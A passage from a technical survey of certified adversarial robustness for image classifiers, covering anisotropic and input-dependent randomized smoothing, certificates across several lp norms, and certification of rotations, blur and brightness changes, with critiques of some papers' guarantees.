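The l1 baseline is surprisingly weak. It uses Laplace noise, for which Yang and colleagues reported 61% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, so even the fitted noise falls well short of an older result without fitting. Hong and colleagues used 4,000 samples per image and four noise strengths up to σ = 1, while Yang and colleagues used 100,000 samples and took the best result over a wider range of strengths. The number of samples can't explain much of the gap. At σ = 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.1%, certifying radius 0.5 requires an observed vote share of about 89.4% with 4,000 samples and 88.1% with 100,000, and few images are likely to fall between the two. Chance can't explain much either,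 because the standard error for 500 images is about two percentage points. Most likely, Yang and colleagues trained better networks.

The baseline's zero on ImageNet at radius 2.5 almost certainly comes from the limit that the number of samples places on the certified radius. With 1,000 samples and the usual failure probability of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 2.46σ, and the largest σ was 1. The baseline's average radius over the top fifth of images was 2.43, just below that limit. Cohen and colleagues, with 100,000 samples, certified some ImageNet pictures well beyond it. The fitted noise exceeds the limit because the program can raise the noise scale above 1, so its 2.0% is not evidence that fitting the noise makes classifiers more robust.

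Hong and colleagues also fitted noise to a CIFAR-10 network trained without any noise. At l2 radius 0.1, certified accuracy rose from 10.4% with standard noise to 46.0%. At radius zero, it rose from 10.6% to 98.8%, which is above such a network's usual accuracy on clean images. The fitting procedure requires the smoothed classifier to agree with the base classifier, so the 98.8% probably measures agreement between the two rather than accuracy.

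### Stretching a ball into an ellipsoid

Every noise distribution so far treats all input values alike. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu et al., 2025) uses anisotropic noise, where each value has its own amount. Its method, UCAN, converts an existing certificate into a new one by linearly transforming the noise, so it doesn't need a search like UniCR's.

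Let ε be noise with a known certified radius R in some norm. UCAN adds Σε + μ to the input instead, where Σ is an invertible matrix and μ is a fixed offset. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every change δ that satisfies

‖Σ⁻¹δ‖ ≤ R.

The proof treats the stretching as part of the classifier. Feeding stretched noise to f is the same as feeding ordinary noise to a new function f′ that stretches its input and then applies f. The original theorem holds for any function, so it holds for f′. A change of Σ⁻¹δ to the input of f′ is a change of δ to the input of f. As long as Σ and μ are the same for every input, the new certificate is as sound as the original.

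In practice, Σ gives each value its own scale and leaves out any correlation between values, because a full matrix for an ImageNet picture would have about 23 billion entries. Take two input values with scales 0.5 and 2, Gaussian noise with σ = 1 before stretching, and a vote share of 97.7%, so that R = 2. The certified region is the ellipse

(δ1/0.5)² + (δ2/2)² ≤ 4,

which reaches 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The largest circle inside it has radius 1, and in general the certified ball has the smallest scale times R as its radius.

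Hong and colleagues also measure the region by its volume. They multiply R by the geometric mean of the scales, which gives the radius of a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid. In the example, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, so this radius is 2. But the certificate doesn't cover every change of length up to 2. The change (1.5, 0) has length 1.5 and lies outside the ellipse, because 1.5/0.5 is 3, which is greater than R = 2.

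In high dimensions, the two measures can differ greatly. Suppose 3,071 values of a CIFAR-10 image have scale 1 and the remaining one has scale 0.01. That one value lowers the volume measure by about 0.15% but shrinks the radius of the certified ball by 99%. An attacker who knows the scales will attack along the short axis. Hong and colleagues report both measures and state that the volume measure is auxiliary, not a formal guarantee.

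Two of the three ways they choose the scales give every input the same noise, so the theorem applies directly. The first is a fixed pattern with less noise in the centre of the picture, where the object usually is. The second is a single set of scales and offsets that a small network learns for the whole dataset. Measured by the certified ball, the fixed pattern helped slightly on some data and did worse than ordinary noise on CIFAR-10. The learned scales improved the radius slightly and the volume much more.

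The formula for the certified ball depends only on the smallest noise scale, so a designer could reduce all the other scales to that value without shrinking the ball for a given vote share. The classifier would then face less noise, and its vote share would normally rise. Unequal scales make more sense when the attacker's limits also differ between values, as in a table with one column for age and another for income.

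The third way gives each image its own noise. One network reads the image and produces the offsets, then a second network produces the scales. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by l2 radius, alongside the best earlier results that Hong and colleagues list.

| l2 radius | Standard Gaussian smoothing | Best earlier method listed | UCAN, noise per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 81% | 83% |
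| 0.75 | 32% | 57% | 80% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 41% | 75% |
| 2.25 | 4% | 23% | 65% |

The widely quoted gain of "up to 182.6%" is the relative increase from 23% to 65%. The corresponding headline gain on ImageNet, 121.1%, uses the volume measure, and the largest gain by radius is 100%. Against l-infinity changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the reported accuracy is 70%, compared with 32% for the best earlier method. The extra networks increase the time per ImageNet picture only from 27.09 to 27.43 seconds.

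Unequal scales can hardly explain such large gains in the radius of a ball, which would be an extraordinary advance if the guarantees were valid. The other change is that the noise now depends on the image.

### When the altered input gets different noise

The smoothing theorem compares the votes around x with the votes around x + δ under the same noise. If the system chooses the noise based on the input, an attacker who submits x + δ also changes the noise.

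Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and the base classifier returns A between −1 and 1 and B elsewhere. At x = 0, the system chooses σ = 0.5, so A gets 95.4% of the votes and the Gaussian formula gives a certified radius of about 0.85. An attacker then submits x = 0.3, for which the system chooses σ = 5. A now gets about 16% of the votes, so the answer changes to B at about a third of the certified distance.

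Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, found that earlier methods that vary σ with the input lacked formal guarantees. When σ differs between x and x + δ, a valid proof must allow for a worst-case region that is a ball, or everything outside a ball, instead of a half-space. In high dimensions, a classifier with such a region can distinguish the two noise levels with very little error. The length of the noise on a CIFAR-10 image varies by only about 1.3% from one sample to the next. If σ changes by 5%, the lengths barely overlap, so a classifier that depends only on the noise length could give one answer at x and another at x + δ.

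Súkeník and colleagues computed how far σ can fall before certification becomes impossible at every distance. The table gives the smallest ratio of the new σ to the old one at which certification is still possible.

| Data | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, a constant σ of 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.5. To certify even a radius of 1 with varying noise, every image within that distance would need a σ of at least 95.3% of the original image's. The actual limit is stricter, because the table accounts for the change in noise but not the shift of the input. Súkeník and colleagues built a method that respects such limits, but Anderson and colleagues report that it did not notably improve certified accuracy over constant noise.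 *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) also describes its benefit as quite limited.

Another way to keep the proof valid is to store the noise parameters chosen for earlier inputs and reuse them. According to Hong and colleagues, ANCER and RANCER, two earlier methods for certifying ellipsoids, have to do this when they fit noise to each input. ANCER scales the noise separately for each value, and RANCER also allows rotated ellipsoids. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* describes an earlier method that divides the input space into regions as test inputs arrive and assigns a constant σ to each region. An altered version of a known input then falls into the same region and gets the same noise. The drawback is that an answer can depend on which inputs came before, and the system can't process inputs in parallel.

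UCAN has no such memory. Hong and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one, because they fix the noise after seeing the clean input and keep it the same for every altered version during certification. Their theorem is correct for a classifier whose noise stays fixed. But their prediction algorithm generates the noise parameters from whatever input it receives, and a deployed system can't determine whether that input is clean. The theorem therefore applies to a different classifier from the deployed one.

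The offset makes this gap especially serious. Suppose the network that generates offsets recognises cats and turns every picture of one into the same standard cat picture. The base classifier then labels almost all noisy copies of that standard picture "cat", so every cat gets a large certified radius. If a tiny change to the original picture makes the offset network mistake the cat for a dog, the network adds the offset for a dog instead, and the system answers "dog". The certificate doesn't measure how easily the offset network can be fooled.

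UCAN's trained networks needn't behave so extremely, but Hong and colleagues observe that the networks produce large offsets to compensate for heavy noise, and that the object remains recognisable even with scales close to 1. This could explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls only from 85% at radius zero to 65% at radius 2.25. These results can't count as certified robustness of the deployed system. They would be valid if someone trusted fixed the noise using a clean reference, such as a stored passport photograph, and the system then used that noise for every later version. The same objection applies to the noise that UniCR fits to each image, so the rise from 38.6% to 48.4% is unproven even if the search for the boundary is perfect.

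### Certifying the choice of noise

A system can let the noise depend on the input and still have a valid proof if it also certifies the choice of noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* does this with two smoothed classifiers. The first chooses the noise level σ from a short list by majority vote under a fixed amount of noise, and the usual theorem gives a radius within which that choice can't change. The second classifies the input with the chosen σ and has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, so if the choice of σ is certified up to 0.8 and the class up to 1.2, the system can guarantee its prediction up to 0.8.

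The guarantee holds because, within the smaller of the two radii, every altered input gets the same σ as the original, so the ordinary Gaussian theorem applies as if σ were constant everywhere. For the same reason, the limits that Súkeník and colleagues found don't arise. Both radii come from sampling, so each gets half of the allowed failure probability, which keeps the chance that either is wrong at or below the total.

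The reported gains are much smaller than UCAN's. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was higher than that of earlier input-dependent methods by 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0, in relative terms. On ImageNet, the gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Prediction takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

The same construction should work for anisotropic noise. A first smoothed classifier could choose from a short list of fixed scales and offsets, and UCAN's linear theorem would then certify the second stage. The system could no longer generate new noise for every image, and its certified radius could never exceed the distance within which the choice of noise stays the same.

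## Can one guarantee cover several norms at once?

A certificate in one norm always implies weaker guarantees in the others, because the norms bound each other. For an input with d values, every change δ satisfies

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d·‖δ‖∞.

An l2 radius of r is therefore also an l1 radius of r. It guarantees an l-infinity radius of only r/√d, as noted earlier, so an l2 radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image gives an l-infinity radius of about 2.3/255. Certifying 8/255, a common target for this dataset, would take an l2 radius of 1.74. Converting in the other direction is worse, since an l-infinity radius of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03.

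Certifying each norm separately avoids these losses but can leave changes that mix the two norms uncovered. Suppose a classifier of MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, is certified at some image for l1 radius 1 and l-infinity radius 0.1. The first certificate covers turning a single black pixel white, and the second covers adding 0.1 to every pixel. An attacker who makes half of each change adds 0.55 to one pixel and 0.05 to all the others. The result has size 39.7 in l1 and 0.55 in l-infinity, so neither certificate covers it. Together, the two balls look like a box with a long spike along each axis, and the mixed change lies between the spikes.

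### Filling the space between two balls

An affine classifier, whose class scores are weighted sums of the input values plus constants, has no such gap. Its margin at a weighted average of two changes is the same weighted average of its margins at each. If the margin is positive on both balls, it is therefore also positive on their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of their points. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, calculated, for every other norm, the largest ball that fits inside this hull.

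For l2, a short argument gives nearly the same answer. Let m be the margin at the input and w the vector of coefficients. The best l1 attack changes only the input value with the largest coefficient, so an l1 radius of ε₁ means that no coefficient exceeds m/ε₁ in absolute value. The best l-infinity attack changes every input value, so an l-infinity radius of ε∞ means that the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most m/ε∞. The sum of the squared coefficients is at most the largest absolute value times the sum of the absolute values, and therefore at most m²/(ε₁ε∞). The l2 distance to the decision boundary is m/‖w‖₂, so it is at least √(ε₁ε∞).

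With ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, this is √0.1, or about 0.316. The exact formula for any p between 1 and infinity is

ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. Here the ratio is exactly 10, so α = 0, and q = 2 gives 1/√10, which agrees. No larger l2 radius is possible. A change of 0.1 to each of ten pixels has size 1 in l1, 0.1 in l-infinity and 0.316 in l2, and a classifier that weights those ten pixels equally can have its boundary exactly there.

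The table compares the l2 radii that follow from the same two certificates.

| Basis for the l2 radius | 784 values | 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion between norms | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Largest l2 ball inside the two balls together | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Largest l2 ball inside their convex hull | 0.316 | 0.316 |

The value in the second row is so small because an attacker can leave both balls with a small l2 change. Changing one pixel by slightly more than 0.1 leaves the l-infinity ball, and changing each of the other 783 by about 0.00115 brings the l1 size up to 1. The hull contains this change, and the hull's l2 radius doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Croce and Hein calculate that at the most favourable ratio of ε₁ to ε∞, which is √d, the hull's l2 radius is about 3.8 times that of the two balls for MNIST and 5.3 times for CIFAR-10.

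### From affine classifiers to ReLU networks

A ReLU network is affine only within the region around an input where no ReLU switches on or off. Each ReLU gives this region a flat boundary, and the decision boundary against each rival class is also flat inside the region. One pass through the network gives the equations of all these boundaries. The lp distance from x to a boundary v·z + b = 0 is |v·x + b|/‖v‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

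Let ρ₁ and ρ∞ be the smallest of these distances in l1 and l-infinity, counting both kinds of boundary. No boundary crosses the l1 ball of radius ρ₁ or the l-infinity ball of radius ρ∞. Both balls contain x, so they lie on the same side of every boundary, and so does their convex hull. The network is therefore affine on the hull and gives the same answer throughout it, so the formula above, with ρ₁ and ρ∞ in place of ε₁ and ε∞, gives a radius for every norm in between.

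For ordinary networks these radii are tiny, because some ReLU is always close to switching. Croce and Hein therefore add a penalty during training, called MMR-Universal, that pushes the boundaries away from the training images. For a boundary at distance t, the penalty is

max(0, 1 − t/γ),

which falls from 1 at the boundary to 0 at the target distance γ. The l1 and l-infinity distances have separate targets and weights. The penalty applies to every decision boundary and to the nearest ReLU boundaries, whose number falls during training from 20% to 5% of the hidden units. On a misclassified image, the distance to a decision boundary counts as negative, so the penalty exceeds 1. No l2 term is necessary, since the hull takes care of the norms in between.

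Croce and Hein tested small convolutional networks on four datasets, including Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and German traffic signs. An image counted towards the certified share only if verifiers proved its l1, l2 and l-infinity balls safe. The table shows accuracies converted from their error rates, and the robust figures are based on 1,000 test images.

| Data | Radii: l1, l2, l-infinity | Accuracy | Certified for all three | Best other training method, certified |
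|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 97.0% | 79.2% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 81.4% | 47.1% | 13.2% |
| Traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 84.0% | 47.6% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 53.0% | 35.4% | 2.0% |

The CIFAR-10 figure can't be far below the true value, since only 36.2% of the images survived attacks. However, these percentages come from general-purpose verifiers, which can certify balls that extend past the affine region. The hull argument doesn't apply outside that region, so the guarantee covers only the three balls, not the points between them.

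The other methods' near-zero results can mean either that the verifier can't prove a network's robustness or that the network is vulnerable. One MNIST network with certified training for l-infinity alone had a certified accuracy of 95.6% in that norm and 0% in l1 and l2. But its error under l1 and l2 attacks was only 3.6% and 2.8%, so it may well have been robust in those norms too. A traffic-sign network trained in the same way was vulnerable, with an error of 87.8% under l1 attacks and 36.1% under l-infinity attacks.

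### Every norm from one gradient

A convex score function allows a much simpler certificate. A convex function curves upwards, so it never falls below any of its tangent planes. Suppose a two-class classifier returns class 1 whenever a convex score g is positive. If x is in class 1, then for every change δ

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ ≥ g(x) − ‖∇g(x)‖_q·‖δ‖_p,

where ∇g(x) is the gradient of g at x and q is again the partner of p. The last expression is positive, and the answer is still class 1, as long as

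‖δ‖_p < g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖_q.

The gradient doesn't depend on the attacker's norm, so a program computes it once and then measures its length with a different norm for each radius. If g(x) = 3 and the gradient is (2, −1, 2), the l1 radius is 3/2 = 1.5, the l2 radius is 3/3 = 1 and the l-infinity radius is 3/5 = 0.6.

The tangent plane also covers mixed changes. If the attacker adds a change a and a change b, the same inequality shows that the answer stays class 1 when

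‖a‖₁/R₁ + ‖b‖∞/R∞ < 1,

where R₁ and R∞ are the l1 and l-infinity radii. With radii of 1 and 0.1, the half-and-half attack on the MNIST digit lies exactly on this limit, so any smaller version of it is provably harmless.

Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues built classifiers of this kind in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*. Their networks use ReLUs and allow only nonnegative weights between hidden layers, which keeps the score convex. Convexity limits what the networks can represent, because the inputs assigned to class 2 must form a convex set. For harder data, they therefore put a fixed feature map in front of the network. The map for CIFAR-10 subtracts the average colour and also passes on the absolute value of each difference. The certified radius must then be divided by the largest factor by which the map can stretch a change in the input, which is 2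 in l1, √2 in l2 and 1 in l-infinity.

The certificate protects only class 1, because a tangent plane bounds a convex function from below but not from above. For example, the scores 100x² − 1 and 10,000x² − 1 both have value −1 and slope 0 at x = 0, so both assign that input to class 2. The first becomes positive when |x| exceeds 0.1 and the second when |x| exceeds 0.01, and steeper curves would do so even sooner. The value and gradient therefore can't guarantee any radius for class 2.

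Protecting one class is enough when attackers have only one goal, such as getting malware past a filter. But a filter that labels everything as malware would have unlimited radii, so Pfrommer and colleagues compare methods at the threshold where both classes have equal accuracy. Their malware experiment represents each file as a 512 by 512 image with one pixel per byte, so an l1 radius of r covers arbitrary changes to r bytes. They report l1 radii about a hundred times as large as those from smoothing, at 97.9% accuracy. They concede that this has little immediate practical value, because reordering unrelated instructions changes many bytes without changing what the program does.

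On cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, the convex network was right 68.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The other methods ranged from 61.6% to 76.1%. Certification took 0.0018 seconds per image, compared with 5.8 seconds for Gaussian smoothing. The l1 radii matched or exceeded those of the other methods on all datasets, while the l2 and l-infinity radii were comparable. The l1 radii compare better because the formula divides them by the largest entry of the gradient, which tends to shrink as images grow and single pixels matter less, whereas it divides the l-infinity radii by the sum of all the entries.

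### Training one network for several norms

For networks without a convex score, designers can run a verifier once for each norm and train the network to pass all the checks. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) presents a version of this approach called CURE. Its main measure is union certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proves that no perturbation within the l1, l2 or l-infinity ball changes the classification.

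Training for one norm can leave a network with little or no certified accuracy in another. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 1.0 in l1, a network trained for l-infinity had a certified accuracy of 36.3% in that norm but 6.0% in l2. A network trained for l2 reached 56.5% in l2 and 0% in l-infinity. Certified accuracy against all three norms together was 3.5% for the first network and 0% for the second.

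CURE starts from an existing l-infinity method that finds an adversarial example and then propagates a small box of values around it. The l2 version also propagates boxes instead of balls, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation because the bounds become less precise. The looser bounds affect only how well the network learns, since the verifier checks the real l2 ball afterwards. The simplest ways to combine the two training losses are to add them, to use the larger one for each image, or to apply each to half the images. None of these trains directly for l1.

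Bound alignment is meant to make the same images certifiable in both norms. The union error is the share of images that fail in one norm plus the share that pass in that norm but fail in the other, and alignment is intended to reduce the second share. For each rival class, interval propagation gives an upper bound on how far the rival's score can rise above the correct class's score. CURE converts these bounds into a probability distribution over the classes, once for l2 and once for l-infinity, and penalises the KL divergence between the two distributions. It applies this penalty only to images that interval propagation already certifies in one of the norms.

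Jiang and colleagues motivate the penalty with a theorem that bounds the union error. The bound is small when an image has large certified margins in both norms, but it contains no KL divergence, so the support for alignment is experimental. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to the version that uses the larger loss raised union certified accuracy from 16.8% to 23.6%.

A second addition, gradient projection, mixes weight updates from ordinary training into certified training. From the same starting weights, the program runs one epoch (a full pass through the training data) of each and compares the two updates layer by layer. If they point in broadly the same direction, it scales the ordinary update by their cosine similarity and mixes it with the certified one; if they conflict, it discards the ordinary update. This raised the 23.6% figure to 26.3% and added about 6% to the training time.

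The full results of the 2026 journal version show gains in union robustness over the network trained for l-infinity of 32.0 percentage points on MNIST, 25.8 on CIFAR-10 and 10.6 on TinyImageNet. The abstract presents these gains as if they were levels of union robustness.

| Data | Radii: l-infinity, l2, l1 | Trained for l-infinity | Best CURE version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3, 1.0, 2.0 | 38.5% | 70.5% | 32.0 |
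| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 1.0 | 3.5% | 29.3% | 25.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255, 36/255, 72/255 | 12.9% | 23.5% | 10.6 |

The best version of CURE differs by dataset. On MNIST, it is the full method, trained from scratch with alignment and projection. On CIFAR-10, it is a network first trained for l-infinity and then briefly retrained with alignment. The retraining lowers ordinary accuracy from 51.8% to 40.2%, while the full method keeps 49.5% and certifies 26.3%. On TinyImageNet, the simple scheme that splits the images between the norms is best, but it beats the full method (22.4%) by only two of the 170 images tested.

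The gain also depends heavily on the radii. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2/255 in l-infinity, 0.25 in l2 and 0.5 in l1, training for l-infinity alone gave a union certified accuracy of 60.3%, and the full CURE method reached 61.2%. The norms conflicted little at these radii because nearly every image certified in l-infinity was also certified in l2 and l1. On CIFAR-100, the norms conflicted heavily at the same radii, and CURE raised union certified accuracy from 14.8% to 30.4%.

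### Changes the network was not trained for

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training for several norms makes other threat models easier to certify. Norm certificates don't cover patches or changes such as rotations, so they used separate verifiers for these. On CIFAR-10, they averaged certified accuracy over three sets of geometric and lighting changes, such as rotations of up to 10 degrees. The average rose from 28.1% for the l-infinity network to 34.9% for the version of CURE that adds the two losses. On MNIST, the best version gained only 0.6 points, from 63.4% to 64.0%. Networks trained for geometric changes did poorly on the norms, with union certified accuracies of 1.6% to 21.5% at the smaller CIFAR-10 radii, compared with 61.2% for CURE.

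For patches of 2 by 2 pixels, certified accuracy rose from 68.9% to 77.4% on MNIST and from 0% to 16.0% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result varies widely between versions of CURE, with 10.1% for the full method and 0.1% and 0.2% for two of the simple versions. Training for two norms therefore doesn't reliably help against patches. The networks in this test were trained with the small radii from the TinyImageNet row, so the 16.0% and the 29.3% come from different networks.

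### A result from attacks

Some work pursues union robustness without proofs. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) train one network against l1 attacks and another against l-infinity attacks, then find a curve of intermediate networks that connects their weights. They use four networks from this curve to build alternative versions of a few layers. For each input, a small router chooses which version of each of these layers to run. An attacker could try to steer the input towards a version that is weak in the attacker's norm, so Zhang and Wang exclude networks with poor accuracy in any of the three norms.

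Zhang and Wang measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and reported union accuracy higher than the best earlier method's by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy under l-infinity attacks alone was 19.7% on CIFAR-100, so union accuracy can't exceed that. CURE's figure on the same dataset is higher, at 30.4%, but Zhang and Wang allowed an l-infinity change four times as large, an l2 change twice as large and an l1 change 24 times as large.

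Even at equal radii, the two numbers wouldn't be comparable, because the 30.4% is a lower bound on robustness and a figure from attacks is an upper bound. A fair comparison would need both networks attacked and certified at the same radii. For Robust CurveMoE, the proof would also have to show that no allowed change makes the router select a combination of layers that returns a wrong answer.

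## How are rotation, blur and other image transformations certified?

Rotating a photograph by ten degrees changes almost every pixel, so no useful norm ball contains the result. But the attacker chooses only one number, the angle. Brightness, blur and zoom work the same way. A threat model for such a change consists of a transformation φ(x, a), which applies a setting a to an image x, and a range for a. The perturbation set is a curve through the space of images, or a low-dimensional surface if there are several settings. A certificate covers a range of settings, such as all rotations of up to ten degrees.

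### Noise on the setting

Randomized smoothing can use this description directly. The defender applies the transformation to the input many times, each time with a random setting, and takes a vote over the results. For brightness, the random setting is a single number ε added to every pixel. If the attacker brightens the image by b, the distribution of settings moves by b, and the Gaussian proof carries over with one dimension in place of thousands. The certified range is

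|b| < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.3 and p_A = 0.99, this is 0.3 × 2.33, or about 0.7 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a brightness shift that large has a Euclidean length of about 270, far beyond any l2 radius that pixel noise can certify. The range can be so large because the proof covers only brightness shifts of the image, which lie along one line, and does not cover changes to individual pixels.

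In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) built a general framework on this idea. For brightness shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction on ImageNet, they certified 70.0% of images, and the smoothed classifier's accuracy without an attack was 72.2%. An undefended network's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 18.4% under their strongest attack in the same range.

### Why composition matters

The deployed system applies a random transformation to an image that the attacker has already transformed. For brightness this causes no difficulty, because adding the attacker's change b and then the random noise ε gives the same image as adding b + ε once. The votes on the altered image are therefore votes on the original image with the noise shifted by b, as the proof requires.

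Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice, once with a fixed setting and once with a random one, always has the same effect as applying it once with some combined setting. The combined setting must vary smoothly with the random one, and different random settings must give different combined settings. If the combined setting is the sum of the two, the transformation is additive.

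Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve. It is additive if its strength is the square of the curve's width: a blur of strength 4 followed by one of strength 9 equals a single blur of strength 13. Since strengths are never negative, the defender can use one-sided noise. Exponential noise with mean m certifies all strengths below

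−m ln(2(1 − p_A)).

For m = 10 and p_A = 0.99, this is about 39, while the Gaussian formula with the same standard deviation would give 23.

Brightness and contrast together are resolvable but not additive. Suppose the transformation adds b to every pixel and then multiplies by e^k. If the attacker uses (k, b) and the noise is (κ, β), the result is

e^(k+κ) (x + b + e^(−k)β).

The attacker's contrast change rescales the brightness noise. If it multiplies pixel values by 1.4, brightness noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 acts as if its standard deviation were 0.29. The proof first bounds how far this smaller spread can lower the winning class's vote, then applies the Gaussian formula to the reduced vote.

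The algebra also assumes that pixel values can go below 0 or above 1, which an ordinary image file doesn't allow. If an attacker brightens a pixel at 0.8 by 0.4, it is clipped to 1 instead of reaching 1.2. If the noise then subtracts 0.4, the pixel ends up at 0.6 instead of 0.8. Li and colleagues note that they certify pure brightness and contrast changes, without this clipping, so strictly their certificates don't cover a photograph in which bright areas have turned solid white.

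Their treatment of shifts has a more serious problem. They state that moving an image by whole pixels is additive if mirrored pixels fill the empty edge. Take a row of four pixels, a, b, c, d. Moving it one step right gives b, a, b, c, and moving that one step back gives a, b, c, b. The pixel d is lost, so the two shifts don't cancel and the proof doesn't apply. It would apply if pixels that leave on one side came back on the other. Without such wrapping, the reported 50.0% on ImageNet for shifts of up to 100 pixels is unproven. However, a program can test a deterministic classifier on every whole-pixel shift in this range, about 31,400 in total. VeriVis, which does this, reached 43.2%.

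### Rotation and the error between samples

After a rotation, most pixels of the new image correspond to points between the pixels of the old one. Software usually computes their values by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels. Each rotation therefore blurs the image slightly, and two rotations by 15° don't give exactly the same image as one by 30°. Scaling has the same problem. Neither transformation is resolvable, so a vote over random angles doesn't by itself give a guarantee.

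TSS solves this by returning to Gaussian noise on the pixels. To certify a range of angles, it takes three steps:

1. Rotate the clean image to N evenly spaced angles in the range.
2. Compute a number M such that every rotation in the range lies within Euclidean distance M of one of these N images.
3. Run ordinary Gaussian smoothing on each of the N images. Certify the range if all of them receive the original class with an l2 radius above M.

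The certified balls around the N images then cover the whole curve of rotated images, including everything that interpolation does between the sampled angles.

The second step needs its own proof because distances measured at a few angles don't limit the distances in between. TSS places a finer grid between each pair of neighbouring angles, measures the distances there and adds a margin. The margin depends on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle, which follows from the colour differences between adjacent pixels and their distance from the centre. The fine grid takes little compute because it doesn't involve the classifier. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 angles with a grid of 200 points between neighbours, and computing the bound took less than 2 seconds per image. A single, equally fine grid would need smoothing at about 111,000 angles.

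Each check in the third step can go wrong with probability 0.1%, but the probability of a false certificate is still at most 0.1% over all 556 angles. A false certificate requires every angle to pass, including at least one that should fail, and that angle passes with probability at most 0.1%. The program can save time by stopping work on the image at the first failure, and on an angle once its radius exceeds M, provided the vote estimate stays valid under early stopping.

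The table gives certified accuracies for TSS on 500 test images per dataset, with a failure probability of 0.1%. Blur is measured by the strength defined above.

| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 98.2% (±50%) | 87.0% (±40%) | 70.0% (±40%) |
| Brightness and contrast | 97.6% (±50% each) | 82.4% (±40% each) | 61.4% (±40% each) |
| Gaussian blur | 90.6% (up to 36) | 63.6% (up to 16) | 51.6% (up to 36) |
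| Rotation | 97.4% (±50°) | 63.6% (±30°) | 30.4% (±30°) |
| Scaling | 97.2% (±30%) | 58.8% (±30%) | 26.4% (±30%) |

Results on ImageNet are worst for rotation and scaling because they need pixel noise, which lowers accuracy far more than noise on a single setting. The classifier smoothed for rotation was only 46.2% accurate on unaltered ImageNet pictures. TSS also blackens everything outside the largest centred circle, which removes about a fifth of a square picture. Under the strongest scaling attacks that Li and colleagues tried, the undefended network was 49.8% accurate and the smoothed one 36.4%, so for scaling on ImageNet the defence provides a proof but lowers accuracy against known attacks. Certifying one ImageNet picture takes roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

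### Three guarantees for a rotated image

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, keep the noise on the angle and treat the interpolation error as a second, smaller attack. If the attacker rotates the image by γ and the defence then rotates it by a random angle β, the error is the difference between this twice-rotated image and the original rotated once by γ + β. Let E be an upper bound on the Euclidean length of this error, including the error from rounding colours to 8 bits. A classifier with a certified l2 radius of at least E gives the same answer for both images, so a vote over random angles behaves as if rotations composed exactly.

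Each vote in this scheme comes from a classifier that is itself smoothed with pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, each image required three million network runs (15,000 noisy copies at each of 200 random angles), which took about 350 seconds. The strength of the guarantee depends on how E is obtained.

A heuristic defence that ignores the error gives no certificate, but it runs in about a second on a CIFAR-10 image. When Fischer and colleagues tried 100 random rotations within ±30° and submitted the most damaging ones, an undefended network was right 26% of the time and the smoothed network 85%.

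A distributional guarantee is a certified accuracy on test images that should hold on average for new images from the same source. One version bounds E separately for each clean test image. Another sets a single E from the training data and estimates the share of images for which it holds, for example 99%.

An individual guarantee applies to the image the system has just received. The attacker may already have rotated that image, so the system has to prove that its answer matches the one for the original without having access to the original. This is automatic for a norm ball, because distance is the same in both directions, but rotating an image back doesn't restore the detail lost in the first rotation. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute a range of possible original values for every pixel. In one example, if the attacker rotated a digit by between 23° and 26°, a certain pixel of the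 original must have had a value between 0.73 and 1. The method then bounds the error over all originals that fit these ranges. The resulting bound E is looser, so the individual guarantee, which is the strongest, is also the hardest to obtain.

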